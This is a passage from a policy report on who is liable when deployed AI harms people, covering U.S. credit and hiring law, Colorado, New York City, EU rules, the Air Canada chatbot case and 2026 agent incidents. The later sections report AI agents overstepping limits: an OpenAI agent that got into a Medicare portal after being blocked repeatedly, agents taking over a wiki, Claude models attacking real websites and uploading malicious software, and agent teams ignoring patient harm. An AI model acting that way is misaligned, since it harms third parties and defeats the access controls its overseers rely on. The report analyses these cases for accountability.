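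The other difficulty is a 1976 Senate report, which said courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices and should use Griggs and Albemarle as guides. The opinion gives the report little weight because it came two years after Congress first banned credit discrimination. But the bureau's own rule notes that Congress "reenacted ECOA in its entirety" in 1976, so a court could treat the report as evidence of how the Congress that passed the current text understood it. That argument would not persuade judges who give little weight to committee reports.

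The main objection to the new rule is that it breaks with settled law. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* says it contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators. The support from courts is weaker than that suggests. Several appeals courts have assumed that ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, but according to the Justice Department none has squarely decided the question. Under Loper Bright, courts don't have to defer to the bureau, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it remains unclear whether they will agree with it.

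Even a court that rejected the bureau's reading might not hold a lender liable for following it. ECOA protects acts done in good faith under an official CFPB rule. Lenders would probably invoke that protection, and borrowers would reply that the rule permits lenders to use a model that produces a disparity but does not require them to.

Financial Services Perspectives (2026) points out that lenders can still be liable for deliberately using a neutral factor as a substitute for race. The Justice Department describes this as choosing a factor because the lender believes it will correlate with a protected characteristic. Upstart's monitor instead asked whether an input's predictive value came solely or largely from that correlation. The monitor's test would catch such an input even if nobody at the company knew about the correlation, but the department's probably would not.

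The change matters most for loans like those Upstart and Earnest make. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains that mortgages remain subject to disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, but that the act does not cover credit cards, personal loans and most car loans. It adds that the rule leaves state discrimination laws in place, including those that recognize disparate impact, and singles out New Jersey. Massachusetts could therefore still bring a case like the one against Earnest under Chapter 93A. But it could no longer count on federal regulators to support the claim that the Cohort Default Rate violated ECOA, and would have to persuade a court that using the figure, or failing to test it, was unfair under state law.

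## Colorado, New York City and the European Union: duties written for deployers

Massachusetts had to argue after the fact that Earnest should have tested its lending models. A legislature can avoid that argument by setting out in advance what deployers must do. Colorado chose a general duty of reasonable care, New York City made employers publish figures on their hiring tools, and the European Union required human oversight and monitoring. Colorado abandoned most of its law before it took effect.

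### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), usually called the Colorado AI Act, required deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination". The duty covered systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions about work, housing, credit, insurance, health care and a few other matters. The act defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" based on race, sex, age or another protected characteristic. Including "impact" meant that the definition covered unintended harm. The act did not define "unlawful", but the word probably excluded differences between groups that a deployer could justify under existing discrimination law.

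The act also required deployers to run a risk-management program that was reasonable in light of a recognized standard, such as the federal government's voluntary framework for AI risk. They had to assess each system's risk of discrimination every year, and again within 90 days of a substantial modification. If they discovered that a system had caused discrimination, they had 90 days to tell the attorney general. People who received an adverse decision could learn the main reasons, correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Companies with fewer than 50 employees could skip the program and the assessments if they did not train the system on their own data and met some other conditions.

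A deployer that complied with these requirements gained a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care, which the attorney general would need evidence to overcome. Suppose the employer in the hiring example had completed every assessment, and one had shown that the penalty for career breaks was holding women's pass rate down to 12%. If the employer kept the penalty without checking whether it predicted performance, its own assessment would be strong evidence of carelessness. If competent testing had missed the problem, the employer would probably have won, even though the screen would have rejected the same women. Under Griggs, by contrast, an employer can still lose after an honest mistake about its screen.

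The duty was also broader than Griggs because it covered risks, so an employer that never tested its screen could have broken the law even if nobody had measured a gap. But only Colorado's attorney general could enforce the act, and the presumption applied only in those cases. The act added no claims or defenses to a rejected applicant's suit under ordinary discrimination law.

### What Colorado changed in 2025 and 2026

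The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) first postponed the start of the duties from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed it on August 28, 2025, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004* (2025).

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block Colorado's AI law, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, according to CFO Dive. The Justice Department moved to join the suit on April 24, 2026, the first time it had joined a challenge to a state AI law. Three days later, a federal court stayed enforcement at the joint request of xAI and the state's attorney general, according to National Law Review (2026).

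Legislators introduced a replacement on May 1. It passed the House 57–6 and the Senate 34–1, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the first one had been "pretty aggressive".

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. Read literally, it leaves the old duties in force for six months, because they were due to begin six months before that date and are not repealed until then. This seems to have had little practical effect, since Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the 2024 act as "never implemented".

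Colorado's new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programs and the impact assessments, as Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) explains. It also drops the annual check for discrimination and the duty to report it, as well as the 2024 act's exemption for systems used solely to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reports that the Justice Department had challenged a diversity provision. That provision was probably this exemption.

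Deployers must now mainly inform people and reconsider decisions. They must tell people that a system will influence a decision and, within 30 days of an adverse outcome, explain in plain language what part the system played. The person can then ask for corrections and for "meaningful human review", which the deployer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, and consider the underlying evidence rather than default to the system's output. WinnResidential's local manager would not have met this standard, because the manager could not open the criminal record behind a refusal.

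These rights can help someone whose file contains a mistake. They would not reveal the 12% and the 20%, because they don't require anyone to compare groups. If a woman appealed, a reviewer would look again at her own thin employment history, and even a fair-minded reviewer might well reject her again.

Colorado kept any existing liability for effects. The new statute confirms that both deployers and developers can be liable under state discrimination law, and that complying with the statute is no defense. It also codifies the no-excuse reading of the responsible act by providing that using automated technology "does not excuse, justify, or provide a defense to" liability under other laws.

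When a discrimination suit succeeds, the court must divide fault between the deployer and the developer. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. Suppose the 880 rejected women won $880,000, and the court found the developer 60% at fault and the employer 40%. The developer would owe $528,000 and the employer $352,000. If the developer went bankrupt, the women might collect only the employer's share, because the act does not make either company liable for the full amount unless existing law already does. Dividing fault is awkward in a disparate-impact case, because liability does not require carelessness. A court could reasonably hold the developer responsible for the formula and the employer for the cutoff.

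The act voids most contract terms that make one company pay for the other's discrimination, although both can buy insurance. Chang answered worries about vendor liability by pointing out that vendors and employers can divide the cost by contract, but they will have much less freedom to do so in Colorado.

Enforcement may be light. Individuals cannot sue under the act itself, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation if correction is possible. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one full-time employee's time.

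The attorney general must also adopt detailed rules by January 1, 2027. The office published a draft in August and a revised draft on October 6 (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear and for a narrower version of a proposed presumption about when a system "materially influences" a decision. The second request matters because the act covers a system only if its output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, and the deployer will usually be the first to judge whether it meets that test. New York City's experience suggests what can happen when nobody checks that judgment.

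### New York City's published ratios

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 on July 5, 2023, according to CIO Dive. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen people for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check it for bias each year, and must publish a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

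The auditor calculates selection-rate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For the screen in the hiring example, the employer would publish a ratio of 0.60 for women but could keep using the screen, because the law sets no minimum ratio. Existing discrimination law still applies, so a rejected woman could use the published figure in a disparate-impact suit.

If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a gap at the cutoff the employer uses. Suppose 470 of the 1,000 women and 530 of the 1,000 men score above the median. The published ratio is 0.89, which looks acceptable. But the employer interviews only the top 16%, and that group could contain 120 women and 200 men. An audit would be more useful if it also reported the ratio at the employer's cutoff.

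The more serious weakness is in how the law defines the tools it covers. They must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, which under the city's rules means that the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that weights a score at 40% and two interviews at 30% each is covered, but one that weights all three equally is not, even though the score may decide many close cases. Employers often have no written weights, so a company can say that its recruiters merely take the score into account, and outsiders cannot check.

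In *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the documents a job applicant would be entitled to see. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

Some of the other employers may have used no automated tool, others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition, and some may have ignored the rules. Wright and colleagues called this result "null compliance", because no one can tell from a missing report whether an employer broke the law.

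Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.80. The law may have worked by leading employers to drop tools with worse results. But an employer with a ratio of 0.60 also has a strong reason to decide that the law does not cover its tool, since publishing the figure would help anyone who wanted to sue. Like the appealed denials in the UnitedHealth case, the published audits are a selected sample, so they provide little evidence about tools without published audits.

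The city did little to investigate. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. DiNapoli's auditors examined the same companies and found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized both the department's reviews and its handling of complaints.

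The 17 cases were only potential violations, and 32 companies are too few to estimate a citywide rate. Still, the department had found only one case in the same group, which suggests that it was missing many. It has since agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better reviews will help with employers who plainly use a covered tool and publish nothing, but will do less about those who have convinced themselves that their tool falls outside the definition. To address that second group, the city could require every employer that uses a scoring tool to file a short statement, in which any employer that believes the law does not apply to it would have to explain why.

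### What the EU AI Act asks of deployers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most of its requirements on developers, which it calls providers. But it also gives deployers duties when they use a high-risk system, a category that includes most tools for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits.

Under Article 26, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data suits the system's purpose and is sufficiently representative. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, tell workers before using the system on them, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them.

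The deployer must also monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Equal treatment is a fundamental right, so an employer that discovered the 12% and 20% rates would arguably have to stop using its screen, at least until it understood the gap. But Article 26 does not expressly require the employer to calculate those rates, so it may learn of them only if the provider's instructions include that calculation.

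Article 27 also requires public bodies and private companies providing public services to complete a fundamental-rights impact assessment before first using most kinds of high-risk system. Companies must do the same before first using AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The assessment identifies the people the system is likely to affect, the specific harms they could suffer, who will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. The deployer then notifies the regulator but does not need its approval. An ordinary private employer screening job applicants does not have to complete an assessment, which is surprising because hiring is where discrimination law has the longest experience with such tools.

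A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. The act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but no right to compensation. A woman who wanted damages for the gap would have to rely on European equality law, which forbids indirect discrimination, a concept close to disparate impact.

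The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for hiring, credit and similar uses. Amendments that the Council of the EU approved in June 2026 moved the start to December 2, 2027 for hiring and credit tools and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), who note the new dates in *Regulating AI Agents*, also doubt that the oversight duties suit AI agents, which companies deploy so that people don't have to supervise each step.

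### When a score counts as the decision

European data protection law already addresses whether a company that supplies a score has made a decision, a question that divided the American tenant-screening cases. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, identified in court only as OQ, after receiving information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained in general terms how its scoring worked but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

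The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument on December 7, 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

The Court worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its formula, and the lender could not explain it because only SCHUFA knew the formula. Mary Louis was in much the same position as the borrower when Metropolitan refused her an apartment over a SafeRent Score that neither she nor her landlord could examine.

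The ruling depended on how much the score mattered in practice rather than on who formally made the decision. The Second Circuit, by contrast, cleared CoreLogic because the landlord's own choices came between CoreLogic's CrimSAFE software and the refusal. The two courts applied different laws to different products, and CrimSAFE produced no score. But a vendor that always leaves the final decision to its customer would have a much weaker defense in Europe if the customer nearly always follows the score.

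SCHUFA's scoring is lawful only if it falls within one of Article 22's exceptions, such as the applicant's explicit consent or a law that authorizes the scoring and protects the applicant's interests. If the exception is consent or the needs of a contract, the applicant can also ask for a person to intervene and contest the decision. These protections concern the process for making a decision about one person, so a credit agency could satisfy them all and still give one group lower scores than another.

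### Two liability directives

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have linked the AI Act's duties to claims for compensation. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, for example that a deployer ignored the instructions for monitoring a high-risk system, because the directive would not have made deployers strictly liable. If that fault had probably influenced the output, and the output had caused the damage, the court could have presumed the link between the fault and the output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

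The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped people who can show that a deployer was careless but cannot trace how that carelessness affected a particular result from an opaque model. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so. Claimants must therefore rely on each country's own rules of fault and proof.

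The EU did pass a new Product Liability Directive in 2024. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link.

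The EU's product liability directive applies mainly to makers, because liability depends on whether the product was safe enough, not on whether a customer was wise to use it. The manufacturer and the makers of defective components are liable first. Importers and some other suppliers can also be liable, particularly when the manufacturer is outside the EU. A deployer becomes liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the system outside the original maker's control, but not merely by running it.

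The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of private data. If a faulty AI controller set fire to a house, the owner could claim against the controller's maker. Discrimination and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves, so the rejected women could not use the directive against the employer or the maker of its screening tool.

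### Judging process and judging results

California and New Jersey have written rules that regulate results directly. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, make it unlawful to use an automated system that discriminates on a protected basis, including through disparate impact. The state's separate privacy rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's new law, as Zweifel-Keegan notes. New Jersey's rules, adopted in December 2025, set out how disparate-impact claims work under the state's discrimination law and cover automated tools in hiring, housing and lending.

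In California, a court may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. Testing can strengthen an employer's defense, but skipping a test is not in itself a violation. Employers must also keep data from their automated systems for four years. In Mobley's case, the applicants' main difficulty has been getting such data, so the duty to keep it may prove as important as the rule against discrimination.

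Colorado's 2024 act would have judged the process a deployer used to prevent bad results. Its replacement regulates only how deployers explain and review decisions, and leaves results to ordinary discrimination suits. New York City requires audits that measure results, but penalizes an employer only for failing to audit, publish or give notice. The EU AI Act also mostly regulates process, although a deployer that learns of a serious danger to people's rights must stop using the system.

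Liability for results and duties to test each work poorly without the other. A plaintiff who sues over results needs figures that only a deployer or vendor is likely to have, and a duty to test would produce them. But testing duties achieve little if an employer can publish a ratio of 0.60 and change nothing. In 2024 Colorado began to combine the two, requiring assessments alongside existing discrimination law. It has since removed the assessments and kept the lawsuits, so rejected applicants can sue but have no easy way to learn that they have a case.

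## AI agents in use: the Air Canada chatbot and the incidents of 2026

Laws on hiring, credit and housing mostly deal with systems that repeatedly make one kind of decision. Organizations also use AI to answer customers' questions and, increasingly, to carry out tasks. The best-known ruling on a deployer's liability for such a system concerns Air Canada's chatbot and a customer's purchase of two plane tickets.

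Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page on which the airline ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets both ways, applied for the discount within a week and never got it, although an Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

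The case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. The argument would have been weak even if Moffatt had spoken to a person, since companies are routinely held responsible for what their employees tell customers. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

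The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that the airline had been careless as well as wrong. Rivers inferred carelessness from the contradiction between the chatbot and the linked page, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada did not say what kind of chatbot it was, so the tribunal decided the case without knowing how often the chatbot was wrong.

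Suppose the chatbot misled one customer in a thousand. If a million people used it in a year, 1,000 would get wrong advice, and if each lost C$650, their total loss would be C$650,000. If 20 of them sued and each won what Moffatt did, the airline would pay about C$16,000, or 2.5% of the loss. Each tribunal member would see one customer's screenshot and wouldn't know whether the chatbot had misled 20 customers or 1,000.

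Misleading one customer in a thousand might also be a good result, if the airline's phone staff had misled three in a thousand. Moffatt would deserve the money either way, but a series of rulings like this one would not show whether Air Canada was right to use the chatbot.

The overall error rate can be low even when a chatbot often gets one question wrong. If only 2,000 of the million customers asked about bereavement fares, and all 1,000 wrong answers went to them, the chatbot misled half the people who asked that question. An airline that checked only overall accuracy would see 99.9% and think it had no problem.

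### What AB 316 leaves for the plaintiff to prove

California has since written the tribunal's answer to Air Canada into a statute, AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not assert "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The statute's definition of AI is broad enough to cover a chatbot, a résumé screen or an AI agent (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). The law firm Baker Botts more accurately calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

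AB 316 removes a defense but doesn't create a claim. An analysis for the California Legislature cites the existing rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. A customer in Moffatt's position would still have to prove that the company was careless and that this caused a loss, and the rejected women in the hiring example would still have to prove the disparity. The defendant can also present evidence that someone else was at fault, so a deployer may blame its vendor but not the software. Like Colorado's 2026 act, AB 316 adopts only the no-excuse reading of the responsible act.

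The statute also lets a company argue that nobody could have foreseen what its AI agent did. This could bring back part of the defense the statute abolishes, that the agent acted on its own, because the same evidence may support both arguments.

Whether a chatbot's mistake was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly the court describes it. Nobody at Air Canada could have predicted that the chatbot would misinform Moffatt on a particular Friday, but a company that answers a million questions a year can predict that some of the answers will be wrong, and it can use its records to estimate how many and on what subjects. A court that considers the chatbot's aggregate behavior will therefore find most such mistakes foreseeable.

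### The Medicare portal

In 2026, AI agents did several things that the people running them said they had not wanted. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described one incident at a press conference in New York on September 24 (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). He said that on June 18 OpenAI's research team had used an internal model to research public spending on medicine. After being blocked repeatedly, the AI agent gained unauthorized access to a portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read public and non-public files and wrote files to the server. Albanese said there was no evidence that it had affected any individual.

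OpenAI did not notice the breach for weeks. Its security team had recorded it by August 12, after looking back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to documents quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On September 10 OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public. That was 84 days after the breach and at least four weeks after OpenAI knew of it. Agency staff first saw the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

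Albanese complained directly to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said that it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" and the delay unacceptable. A government taskforce was to examine whether the breach violated Australian law, and Albanese said the government would seek advice on involving the federal police.

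OpenAI has so far answered for the breach to ministers and the press, but holding it liable in court would be harder. A negligence claim requires a loss, and the main loss here was probably the cost of investigating. Computer-crime laws usually require that someone meant to gain access without permission, but OpenAI's researchers had apparently asked only for information about spending. As with a biased hiring model, there may be nobody who had bad intent.

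Outsiders also learned belatedly of an incident besides the Medicare breach. According to Fortune (2026), a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, and OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressed employees to do so. Like New York's published audits, the incidents a company chooses to reveal are a poor guide to how often its agents do harm.

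### Anthropic's tests on real websites

Anthropic disclosed its own incidents between July and September. During cybersecurity tests, its Claude models attacked real systems that they had been told were simulated. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

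Anthropic judged the models' behavior misaligned but narrow. The models kept to their assigned exercises, did not hide their actions, and in some cases tried to stop. The company thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible, but the faulty setup does not fully explain the behavior, because Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real.

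In these incidents, the same company developed and deployed the AI, although an outside partner had built Anthropic's tests. Having one company in both roles made it fairly easy to say who was responsible and made the evidence easier to find, because the company could search its own records. A random check of even a million of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts would probably have missed the few runs that mattered.

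A company that rents an agent is in a weaker position because its vendor may hold the transcripts. The company then cannot search them, and the vendor may not know what the company had authorized the agent to do. The incidents of 2026 offer little guidance on how to divide responsibility between the company and the vendor.

### Why an agent's results are hard to add up

A résumé screen applies the same test to every application, so an expert can compare the pass rates of two groups. But an AI agent's tasks vary. It might book a flight, answer a complaint and correct a spreadsheet. Suppose it fails at 1% of simple tasks and 10% of complicated ones. If nine tasks in ten are simple, it fails 1.9% of the time. If its users come to trust it and half their requests are complicated, the failure rate rises to 5.5%, even though the agent is no worse at either kind of task. So the deployer has to sort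 tasks by type before it counts mistakes. It also has to decide what counts as a mistake when a task has no single right answer.

A vendor may also replace an agent's underlying model every few months, and last year's results may not hold for the new one. Under *Griggs*, employers are responsible for the practices they maintain, so a test of an old version is weak support for using the current one. A small deployer may never gather enough results on one version to learn much before the vendor replaces it.

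Agents can also hand work to other agents. Anita Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, describes a chain in which one company's agent passes part of a task to another company's agent, which calls a third. No person chose that combination. AB 316 stops all three companies from blaming their software's autonomy, but it does not settle which of them should pay. Without a record of what passed between the agents, the plaintiff may not be able to show where the error occurred.

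Anita Srinivasan would require a log at every handoff, a verifiable identity linking each agent to its developer, and rules for dividing liability. She suggests one rule that would presume the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. The case for logs is stronger than the case for that presumption. A deployer can usually decide whether its agent may call outside agents, and if it lets the agent call any of them, a court can ask whether that was careful.

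The EU AI Act fits these chains badly. Its duties depend on identifying a provider and a deployer for a system with a known purpose, but an agent may bring in another company's tool partway through a task without the deployer knowing. Whether a use is high-risk can also change from one request to the next. An office agent might order paper in the morning and rank job applicants in the afternoon at a manager's request. Only the ranking would be high-risk, and the company might not notice it had started using a hiring tool. The duty to monitor a system according to the provider's instructions is also less useful when the provider could not anticipate the tasks.

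### Teams of agents that neglect the whole

Even when one company runs all the agents, testing one may reveal little about how they behave together. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Siddarth Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to single agents and to teams running on the same model. In one job, the AI had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

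No program could do both. The test used records of 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Catching 27 of them cost at least $144,500 (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500), or $1,445 per patient. The AI therefore had to choose how many cases to miss to save money. The researchers compared the choices of a single agent with those of a team of one project manager and eight programmers, usually running each setup about 30 times.

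With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the team's programs detected sepsis at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients who had it. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about 5 for the remaining two. On another job, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A deployer therefore could not have predicted a team's behavior from tests of a single agent or from the same team's results on a different job.

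Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams kept to their assigned parts. They were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, to notice that it would harm patients, or to fix the harm once they noticed it. Averaged across the models, the share of cases caught was 24 points higher for single agents than for teams. Adjusting for those three behaviors reduced the difference to 4 points.

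This evidence is suggestive, not conclusive. Another AI model labeled the agents' behavior with access to the outcome of each run, which may have influenced its labels even though it had to support them with quotations. The same explanation worked less well for the news recommender. The study also covered only Anthropic's models.

The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change any part of it, and to give every agent a written statement of the safety goals. Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat.

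A court can thus judge a deployer partly on how it organizes its agents. If a hospital relied on a vendor's tests of a single agent and then split the work among nine, the tests would be a poor defense, for much the same reason that Albemarle could not use a study of experienced workers to justify tests for beginners. But a low score in this experiment does not prove carelessness, because the researchers used the single agent's balance between lives and money as their benchmark, and a court might think that balance was wrong too.

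### Harm that no single deployer causes

The agents in those teams had the same goals. In Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen's *Worse Together* (2026), each agent worked for a different person and had to share something scarce with the others. The researchers built 77 scenarios involving a research computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, and a queue for releasing software. They compared these groups of agents with a single agent that served everyone.

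In the clinic, urgent patients needed appointments on a calendar that was already full. The AI succeeded only if it booked the urgent patient in time and found a new appointment for the patient it displaced. When the facts about a patient's condition arrived over several calls, a single agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 92.6% of the time, while separate agents that could message one another succeeded 56.9% of the time. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent succeeded 84.6% of the time and the separate agents 70.2%.

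Groups also became more passive as they grew. When users shared a computing budget, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that ever did anything fell from 82% in groups of four to 25% in groups of sixteen. In the group orders and bookings, other agents nearly always sent one user's special request to the agent that completed the purchase. But when that agent paid, it had the request in view only 47% to 67% of the time, depending on the model.

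Some of the fixes were simple. In the clinic, clearer booking instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 70.5% to 95.3% across all scenarios. A single agent without those instructions achieved 84.3%. For group purchases, the researchers reran failed cases. With a rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the Opus 5 cases succeeded, compared with about 46% when rerun without the rule.

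These were simulations, and having a single agent serve everyone is often unrealistic. Patients at the same clinic, for example, will not all use one assistant. But the experiments show how a group can do badly even when each agent tries to help its own user. In the earlier example of ten employers sharing a biased screen, combining their figures would expose a fault in the screen. But combining the records of forty patients' agents might reveal dozens of missed appointments without showing that any patient had chosen a bad agent.

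A harmed patient would have a better case against the clinic. The clinic runs the calendar, decides whether outside agents may use it, and can see all the requests. It can also impose rules on everyone's agents, as the researchers did when they blocked payment. Holding only each agent's deployer liable would leave out the organization best able to prevent the harm.

### A purchasing agent that makes 50,000 choices a month

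Singapore has begun to work out how responsibility for agents should be divided. In January 2026 it issued a governance framework for AI agents, which Anita Srinivasan describes as the first from any government. In May its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), based on discussions among more than 20 people from Singapore's legal community. Most of them thought that contract and negligence law could deal with many cases, perhaps with some adaptation. They expected victims to have trouble finding out what had happened when many companies were involved, and noted that an outsider generally cannot enforce the promises those companies make to one another.

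The group did not settle who should pay when everyone takes sensible precautions and an agent still does something unexpected, and IMDA made no policy recommendations. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove fault, but the group worried that such liability could have no clear limits and might make others careless. The group also observed that developers shape what an agent can do but know little about how customers will use it, while deployers know how it will be used but are less able to change it.

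The Australian Signals Directorate, the cybersecurity agency that later helped investigate the Medicare breach, gave more specific advice in July, before it had heard of the breach. ASD (2026) urged organizations to set explicit limits on what agents may do alone, log their actions and outcomes, set up alerts for unusual behavior, and make sure they could halt an agent and reverse what it had done. A court could treat this advice as evidence of what a careful deployer does, although it is not a liability rule.

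A hospital group's AI purchasing agent might make 50,000 choices a month. In 1,000 of them, the usual product is out of stock and the agent picks a substitute. Ten of the substitutes contain latex, although the wards had asked for latex-free products because some patients are severely allergic. Only one choice in 5,000 is dangerous, and each dangerous choice may look reasonable to someone who sees only the price and the delivery date.

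The hospital group has to decide how much authority the agent has, because it knows what the products are for. Approving every choice, at a minute each, would take staff 833 hours a month, about five full-time jobs, and at that pace they might still miss the latex. Reviewing only the substitutes, at three minutes each, would take 50 hours. At $40 an hour, that would cost $2,000 a month, or $200 for each dangerous product caught, if the reviewers catch all ten. A hospital that knew these figures and still let the agent choose substitutes unchecked would look careless.

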